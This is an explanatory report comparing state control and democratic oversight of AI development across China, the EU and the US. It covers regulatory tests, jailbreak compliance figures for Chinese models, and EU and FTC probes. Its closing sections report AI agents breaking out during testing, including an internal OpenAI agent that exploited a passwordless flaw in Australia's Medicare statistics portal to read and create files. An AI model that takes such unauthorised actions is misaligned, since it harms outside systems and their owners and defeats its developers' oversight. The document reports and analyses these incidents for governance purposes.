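# Democratic Oversight, State Control and State-Backed Programmes in AI Development

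## What do democratic oversight and state control of AI mean?

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's power to decide what AI anyone may build, release or use. Democratic oversight is the scrutiny and correction of those who hold power over AI, whether officials or company executives, through legislatures, courts, elections, independent agencies and a free press. Either can exist without the other. A government can direct its AI industry closely without being accountable to anyone, and a private company can build AI with no official in charge and still face lawsuits, inspections and critical press coverage. Debates about AI often mistakenly treat "the government should be in charge" and "the public should be in charge" as the same demand.

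### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Compute is the part of AI that governments find easiest to control, because chips are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Governments therefore use export controls, which are laws that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models to named countries.

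Models are harder to restrict than chips. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, which it can do without seeing the stronger model's inner workings. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer has published the weights, neither it nor its government can recall them.

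US federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy papers. President Donald Trump announced the change on 22 September 2026, as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026), and signed Executive Order 14434 a week later. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and does not require agencies to rewrite older regulations or contracts.

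For now, the new term "Super Intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in US law. The definition, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes humans at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), warned of confusion between the two meanings. This confusion has practical consequences because a bill before Congress would ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, while the executive branch applies the same word to products already on sale.

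### How political scientists measure regime type

Regime type is how a country's rulers gain, keep and lose power, on a range from democracy to autocracy. The largest set of measurements comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate each country on specifics such as how hard the government tries to censor the media and whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice. V-Dem combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, the right to vote, and the freedoms of expression and association. Its Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the government between elections, which include civil liberties, the rule of law, and courts and a legislature that can restrain the executive.

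In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use these data to sort 179 countries into four categories. They classify most of the states with large AI ambitions as follows.

| Category | What it requires | AI states in it at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equal civil liberties | Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
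| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness for them to count as democratic | India, Singapore, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |

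China scores in the lowest tenth of countries on the liberal index. It is a party-state, meaning the Communist Party directs government institutions, so no rival party can replace the people who make AI policy.

The United States had counted as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years but lost that status in 2025, when its liberal score fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* puts the drop at about three times the next largest in any country that year. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators attribute it mostly to weaker media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive accountable, with some loss of judicial independence. Indicators of election quality did not change. American voters could therefore still remove a government over its handling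 of AI, but the legislators and reporters they rely on to learn about that handling had become weaker.

The categories are less reliable than the scores. The same four researchers call the cut-off points arbitrary, and the British and Italian entries support this. The United Kingdom scores 0.69 on the liberal index and counts as an electoral democracy, while Italy scores 0.64 and counts as a liberal one, because the sorting draws on more than that index. Nord and colleagues mark both the United States and the United Kingdom as countries that might belong one category higher. V-Dem's experts also rate countries, not AI policy. A high score is evidence that a parliament could hold an AI ministry or company to account, but it doesn't show whether the parliament has ever tried.

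### The levers of state control

A government can have legal power over AI without actually controlling it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The paper addresses the risk that humans will lose control as AI spreads, but its definition also fits government ministries reasonably well. Under this definition, a government that owns half a laboratory but cannot tell what the laboratory's models do has little control.

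Governments have six main levers:

- Ownership, from a few shares to full title. A small stake without votes brings in money and gives no say. Nationalisation is the taking of ownership or decisive control, at once or by steps, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the steps have already begun. He cites reported talks about a 5 per cent US government stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.
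- Funding, through grants, subsidies, cheap compute or sovereign wealth funds. An AI effort that a government funds, owns in part or directs is a state-backed programme, even if a private company runs it. Many such programmes aim at sovereign AI: models, chips or data centres that a state can run without another country's permission.
- Licensing. A developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model, and officials can refuse.
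- Procurement. The government is a customer and sets conditions in its contracts. The more a company depends on defence work, the closer those conditions come to orders.
- Export rules, which decide which foreigners may buy chips or use models.
- Compelled access, where officials can make a company open its models, data or records to them. Inspectors from abroad would need something similar for verification, the means by which parties to an international agreement check that the others keep it.

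In Chin and colleagues' terms, compelled access improves sensing, and licensing is a way to intervene. A government that can compel access but can't require licences can watch a dangerous release without being able to stop it, and if it has only licensing powers, it can stop a release without knowing whether it should.

### The channels of democratic oversight

Oversight lets people outside the controlling group find out what the group did, demand reasons and get decisions reversed. Legislatures have the widest powers because they can pass laws, grant or withhold money and summon witnesses, but they are slow. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes describes two companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up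 to 20 years for violations. Both are still in committee and have no legal force.

Elections can replace the people in charge, but a vote for a party is a vote on all its policies at once. According to Landes, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voters the same season decided roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, passing about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Those results are weak evidence of a mandate on frontier models.

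Courts and independent agencies work case by case. After the November elections, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. A binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Opponents could also challenge the rule in court as compelled speech. Each of these steps gives people outside the White House a chance to object. But the president still felt free to announce a decision that the agency is supposed to make independently.

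The press can expose what other channels miss but cannot force anyone to answer. Outside auditors can examine a company from the inside, but their value depends on who reads their reports. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. According to Arnold & Porter, the auditor reports to that committee. Such an audit may well make a company more careful, but it becomes democratic oversight only when a regulator, a legislature or the public also sees the findings.

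### One lever with and without oversight

Pre-release review, in which officials examine a model before its developer releases it, shows how much the channels matter. The United States set up a version in June 2026 under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Several departments build a classified process for testing how well AI models carry out advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together.

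Trump's order explicitly rules out any mandatory licence, so officials can look at a model but cannot block it. They still have influence because they help choose who gets the strongest models first, and a company that sells to the government may hesitate to decline its voluntary requests.

Voters, reporters and rival laboratories cannot see the tests to check whether the NSA's director has drawn the line in the right place. A company that objects has no claim under the order, which includes the standard clause that it creates no right enforceable in court. Congress can question the director, in closed session if necessary, but it did not write the rules, and the next president can cancel them by signing a new order.

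The channels can be added without changing the review itself. Congress would define the purpose of the tests in a statute. The agency would give the developer written reasons for its decisions, and the developer could appeal to a judge. A legislative committee would see the classified results, an outside auditor with a security clearance would repeat a sample of the tests, and the agency would publish how many models it examined and how many releases it delayed. None of this would require publishing the tests, which could help attackers.

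If pre-launch review were compulsory and there were no channels for outside scrutiny, officials could delay one company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, and speed up approval of a friendly company's. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish either decision from an honest judgement about safety. In China, regulators also assess public-facing AI services before launch. Their review is compulsory, and developers have no opposition party or independent court to turn to.

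### Who controls AI, and who can correct them

That comparison kept the controller the same and changed only its accountability. One can equally change the controller, which gives four combinations.

| | A government controls the AI | A company controls the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can correct the controller** | The European Union's "AI factories", public computing centres whose EU funding an elected parliament votes on and auditors check | A developer that sells in the EU, under new liability rules that let people whom its product harms claim without proving fault |
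| **Outsiders cannot, or barely can** | In an autocracy: AI under China's party-state. In a democracy: the NSA's classified decision on which models count as "covered" | A US developer whose safety checks rest on the voluntary accord and end with its own board |

Some of these examples are less clear-cut than others. The AI factories are infrastructure, and a government that runs a computing centre controls far less than one that runs a frontier model. The NSA case is mild, since developers may stay out of the scheme and Congress can still ask questions. Even under the voluntary accord, Arnold & Porter note, a signatory that breaks its public promises could face claims for deceptive practices, or SEC action if it is a listed company and misled investors.

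A company can also occupy more than one cell. It may decide alone what to train, need a government's permission to sell abroad, and answer to a court when its product injures someone. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and the same goes for accountability.

Shifting control of AI from a company to a government may also weaken oversight of it. Kalash argues that a state that owns part of an AI company profits when the company does, and so has less reason to investigate it, enforce liability rules or break up a monopoly. He proposes putting any public stake in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, out of reach of the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and leaving courts and competition authorities with their full powers. The public would then own a share of the company, but the government would gain almost no control over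 it. This would satisfy people who want citizens to share the profits but do little for those who fear power concentration, the gathering of decisive economic, military or political power in few hands, because the company's executives would still make the decisions.

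## How does China govern AI development?

Under China's main AI rules, a company can train a model without seeking permission, but it cannot offer a chatbot to the public until officials have had a chance to test it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles most of the enforcement. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so the same officials answer to the Party and issue state regulations.

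China's core rules are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued them: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the top planning agency), the police ministry, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries for education, science and industry. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use a model.

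### From training to release

Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it in-house for years without filing anything under these measures. This is a large safety gap, because thieves can steal a model, or its developer can lose control of it, before any public launch. Ethics review rules that several regulators issued in March 2026 narrow the gap a little. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must now set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work needs expert review.

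Under the 2023 measures, a company training a model for a planned public service must use lawfully sourced data, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and take steps against discrimination. The service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", which rules out content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. The company must also explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works if inspectors ask.

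Article 17 adds a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. On paper that is a modest duty. In practice it has grown into something much heavier, as Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found by interviewing Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the process. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and the interviews date from April to June 2024. A typical application then went as follows:

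1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. For a public-facing product, it also submits a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates accounts through which the provincial CAC office, or possibly a contractor, can question the model before launch.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples) and they test it again.
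5. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, and the service then appears on a public list.

Scholars disagree over whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that regulators had turned registration into a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The test accounts and repeated rounds of fine-tuning support Sheehan's view, at least for chatbots and image generators. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again, but for a start-up with a product to sell, waiting indefinitely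 for approval has the same effect as being refused.

The number of approved models has grown quickly since those interviews. The CAC had approved 190 by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. Digital Policy Alert counted 796 by 28 February 2026, plus 481 applications that need only local registration because they call an already filed model. The 2025 additions average nearly two approvals every working day, and one lawyer said as early as 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up. A serious test for dangerous capabilities takes weeks of expert attention, which few of these models can have received.

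### What the tests measure

Companies use a national standard to prepare for filing. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 risks and sets out how to test for them. Each company builds its own banks of test questions and updates them every month. It needs at least 2,000 questions for general output, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. Testers then draw samples from these banks.

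| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% free of it |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
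| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions that a general-purpose model must not refuse (last row) include ones about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore has to train its chatbot to give answers that the censors accept, because a chatbot that refuses all political questions would not pass.

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates socialist core values, starting with incitement to subvert state power. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as leaked trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. No category names biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model, although officials could stretch "endangering national security" to cover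 the weapons and cyberattacks. The 90 per cent pass mark would also be too low for these dangers, because a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 risky questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that they can enforce its tougher parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often. The CAC has not published the questions its own testers ask, though every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected content security to be the top priority.

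### After release

Once launched, an AI service must display its model's name and filing number. It must also label the content it generates, according to a notice from the Beijing authorities (Zhitong Finance, 2025). The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata, so that platforms can recognise synthetic content after users repost it. When a provider finds that its model has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the regulator.

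Services that skip the filing risk a takedown, especially if they have many users. Individuals can also face penalties. The founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the service generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

Since 15 July 2026, further rules have covered AI companions, meaning services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules do not cover customer-service bots, work assistants or educational tools. According to Latham & Watkins, providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. Providers must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and show a notice after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems suicidal, the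 provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The provider must assess its service and send the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this. Suspension of the service is a greater threat to a large company than the fines, which are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

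China is starting to regulate the release of AI models abroad as a separate step. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. Days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without export permission. The controls would apply when a company transfers the model itself or installs it on servers abroad. For open-weight models, only a check before publication could work.

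### Levers outside the AI rules

Private laboratories also face pressure from outside these regulations. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate inside them. In 2018, regulators shut down a joke app belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and now a major AI developer. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, responded with a public apology and a promise to strengthen Party work in the company. Three years later, a state-backed entity bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board, which is far more influence than a 1 per cent stake normally brings. Both cases concern content published on a platform, and neither is evidence that Party committees decide how laboratories train models.

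Travel limits affect frontier AI more directly. Government agencies have begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State-owned enterprises have long held their senior executives' passports, but officials now also restrict people at private companies, choosing them by their importance to the country as well as their rank. By September 2026 the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The government has not publicly confirmed any of this.

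The clearest case of intervention is Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, the US company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion. Chinese authorities quickly opened a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the NDRC summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing in March 2026, and that officials then told them they could not leave the country.

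On 27 April the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in a one-line statement (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). It told the parties to withdraw and cited "laws and regulations" (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). Lawyers at O'Melveny note that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. They conclude that a company cannot escape Chinese scrutiny by moving its headquarters while its technology, founders or research still have ties to the mainland.

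The pressure on the founders is more characteristic of a party-state than the prohibition itself, because other governments also block foreign takeovers. Two executives of a Singapore-based company were barred from leaving China a month before any decision was published. The decision gave no reasons, so other founders cannot tell from it what is allowed.

### What the rules are for, and who disagrees

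Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, describe the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. The test categories fit that description. The CAC sees a chatbot used by millions of people as a publisher that doesn't submit its output for approval, and it has adapted the tools it already used on websites and social media.

Privacy specialists at IAPP note that China's 2026 rules address ethics, autonomous agents and emotional dependence, on which its earlier AI regulations offered little guidance. The rules are still partly political. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the CAC's stated aims for the companion rules include national security alongside users' rights, and the banned content still includes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its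 past. But a ban on virtual girlfriends for 15-year-olds is hard to explain as censorship, and legislators in a democracy could have written it.

Official documents now cover frontier risks, but the tests do not yet. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is advisory and carries no penalties. China also has a frontier safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which mainly represents the country in talks with foreign counterparts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no sign that it was set up, like the British and American institutes, to test frontier models independently.

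Chinese officials have different priorities for AI. The seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures include a planning agency and an industry ministry that want growth, as well as a regulator and a police force that want order. The final text was more lenient than the first draft, and in August 2024 even the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing process and cut companies' compliance costs.

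Provinces and cities have their own reasons to be lenient when reviewing models. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) promotes the city's more than 200 registered models, 30 per cent of the national total, as an achievement. A government that promotes its approvals this way has little incentive to let its local office block them. The central CAC's final approval limits the effect of lenient local review, although Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how much testing the provincial offices do themselves.

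Companies help write the rules they must follow. The roughly forty organisations that drafted the testing standard include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax. Companies also seem willing to test the limits of the rules. In September 2026, according to InternetUA, the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' requests to Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. If they did, Chinese users' data went to Anthropic without passing through any of the controls above.

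### How safe are Chinese models?

The most widely quoted figures appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on chip sales to China. It cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The count also covers only published results, so it does not distinguish laboratories that tested their models privately from those that never tested them.

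How a model behaves is better evidence than what its developer discloses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, gave models overtly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. CAISI belongs to the government of China's main rival in AI, but bias in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The more serious limit is that the result covers only one model, from May 2025, and one jailbreaking technique.

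An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than US frontier models, as Anthropic also reports. So the weakness is not confined to one company or to 2025. A model can fail the American test and still meet the Chinese standard's requirement of 95 per cent refusals, because the standard's refusal test uses questions from a prepared bank and does not call for jailbreaks.

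One of three competing explanations for the gap is regime type. An autocracy that fears dissent more than misuse will test AI models for dissent, and laboratories will focus on what the regulator tests. Reporters and courts that might shame or punish a careless developer are also weaker in China. But a ministry in a one-party state could still add questions about weapons to its tests, and American laboratories began publishing safety evaluations largely without a legal requirement to do so. If regime type matters here, it probably does so by shaping the regulator's priorities, which can change.

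A second explanation is a lack of resources. Anthropic itself argues that Chinese laboratories lack compute, and a laboratory short of chips and money has less of both for safety testing. If this explanation is right, the richest Chinese companies should do noticeably better than the start-ups. The count of 13, as Anthropic cites it, does not separate the two groups, so it cannot show whether they do.

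The third possible explanation is open release. A developer that publishes its weights has less reason to build good safeguards, because anyone can remove them. It also cannot put filters around the model, as a company can when it runs the model on its own servers. But a jailbreak uses the wording of a prompt to get past the model's defences and requires no change to the weights, so openness alone does not account for the 94 per cent figure. Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, which may allow a better test. If those models resist jailbreaks well, open release was a large part of the problem.

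On present evidence, the regulator's priorities and tight resources explain more than autocracy itself does. But nobody has compared Chinese and American models of similar budget and openness under the same attacks, which would settle the question.

### Could this system control AI better than American law?

There is a good case that China could act quickly on AI. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and binding rules took effect by August. The companion rules took effect about three months after publication. The United States still has only bills in committee and a voluntary pre-release review.

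The CAC can keep a public service offline until the developer changes the model. It has already built a system for this, with test accounts, question banks and a national list, and has used it hundreds of times. It could cover frontier risks without a new statute or agency. The standards committee could add cyberattacks and biological weapons to the list of 31 risks, set a pass mark close to 100 per cent and require the tests to include jailbreaks. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, worked on both the testing standard and the Framework 2.0, so the people who would make the change already know the subject. Bit Wise similarly argues that a licensing system built for social control might become a formidable tool against frontier risks.

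Chinese companies are less able to resist rules they dislike than US developers, which can sue, lobby Congress or wait for the next president. Manus tried moving to another country, but this did not free it from Chinese control.

The case is weaker for the most dangerous systems. The licence applies to public services, so it would not cover a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research or sells only to selected customers, unless regulators also removed the exemption in Article 2. The CAC would need testers who can recognise dangerous capabilities, but its staff and contractors have mostly practised recognising forbidden speech. Firm control also makes mistakes harder to find. The government publishes only successful filings, so outside researchers cannot check whether the CAC has ever held back a model for being dangerous.

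## How do democracies oversee AI developers?

A developer in the United States or the European Union (EU) can release a new AI model without an official's approval, so most democratic oversight happens after release. Laws require developers to disclose how they test their models and what has gone wrong, and agencies, legislators, courts and reporters decide how to respond. This oversight depends on news of problems getting out of the company. In the summer of 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into an Australian health portal and then into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The two incidents are the best evidence so far of how well this oversight works.

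### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. All these developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must run adversarial tests, secure the model and report serious incidents. These extra duties still apply if they release the model under an open licence, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

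The Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and it can escalate:

1. It sends a request for information. The request is legally binding, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).
2. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.
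3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).
4. It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

The office sent its first requests on 29 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and it received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic,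 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expect formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

Any such case will face a legal difficulty because the agents got loose during testing, before any release. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would apply to a developer with poor containment only if that happened. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess risks that arise during development. That supports a broader reading, and a court will probably have to settle the question.

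### American state laws

In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

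New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Neither statute requires an official to approve a release.

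OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two state laws and proposes that Congress turn what the three have in common into a federal law. That law would include published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a yearly audit by an independent third party.

Two other California measures address the oversight of AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. The plan's weakness was that developers would choose their own certifier and prefer a lenient one. AB 1405 began as a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. It deals with conflicts of interest more directly, but a register does not oblige any developer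 to hire an auditor.

### Agencies and parliaments

Existing agencies can act without waiting for a law on AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). About two weeks later, it sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relays Axios reporting. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath.

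The FTC has strong investigative powers, but the law it enforces is narrow. A company that advertises a model as safer than its own tests show is a typical target. The law is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a stranger's server during an internal test, although the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when such tests end in real hacks. The agency has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

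Ferguson also sits on a White House AI task force that seems more interested in promoting the industry than in regulating it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. State attorneys general, who don't work for the president, are therefore a valuable second set of enforcers. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before news of the subpoenas broke.

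Parliamentary committees can put a subject on the agenda but usually cannot legislate. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A week earlier, the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* had listed no bill on frontier AI. The committee can embarrass ministers into acting but can't overrule them, because the government controls most of the time Parliament has for passing laws.

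### The Medicare breach, channel by channel

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It discovered that it could send instructions to the server through the portal's public reporting page without a password. It used the flaw to read program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

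Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after searching old test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September, but that the company did not formally notify the government until a week later.

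The notification was an email sent at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

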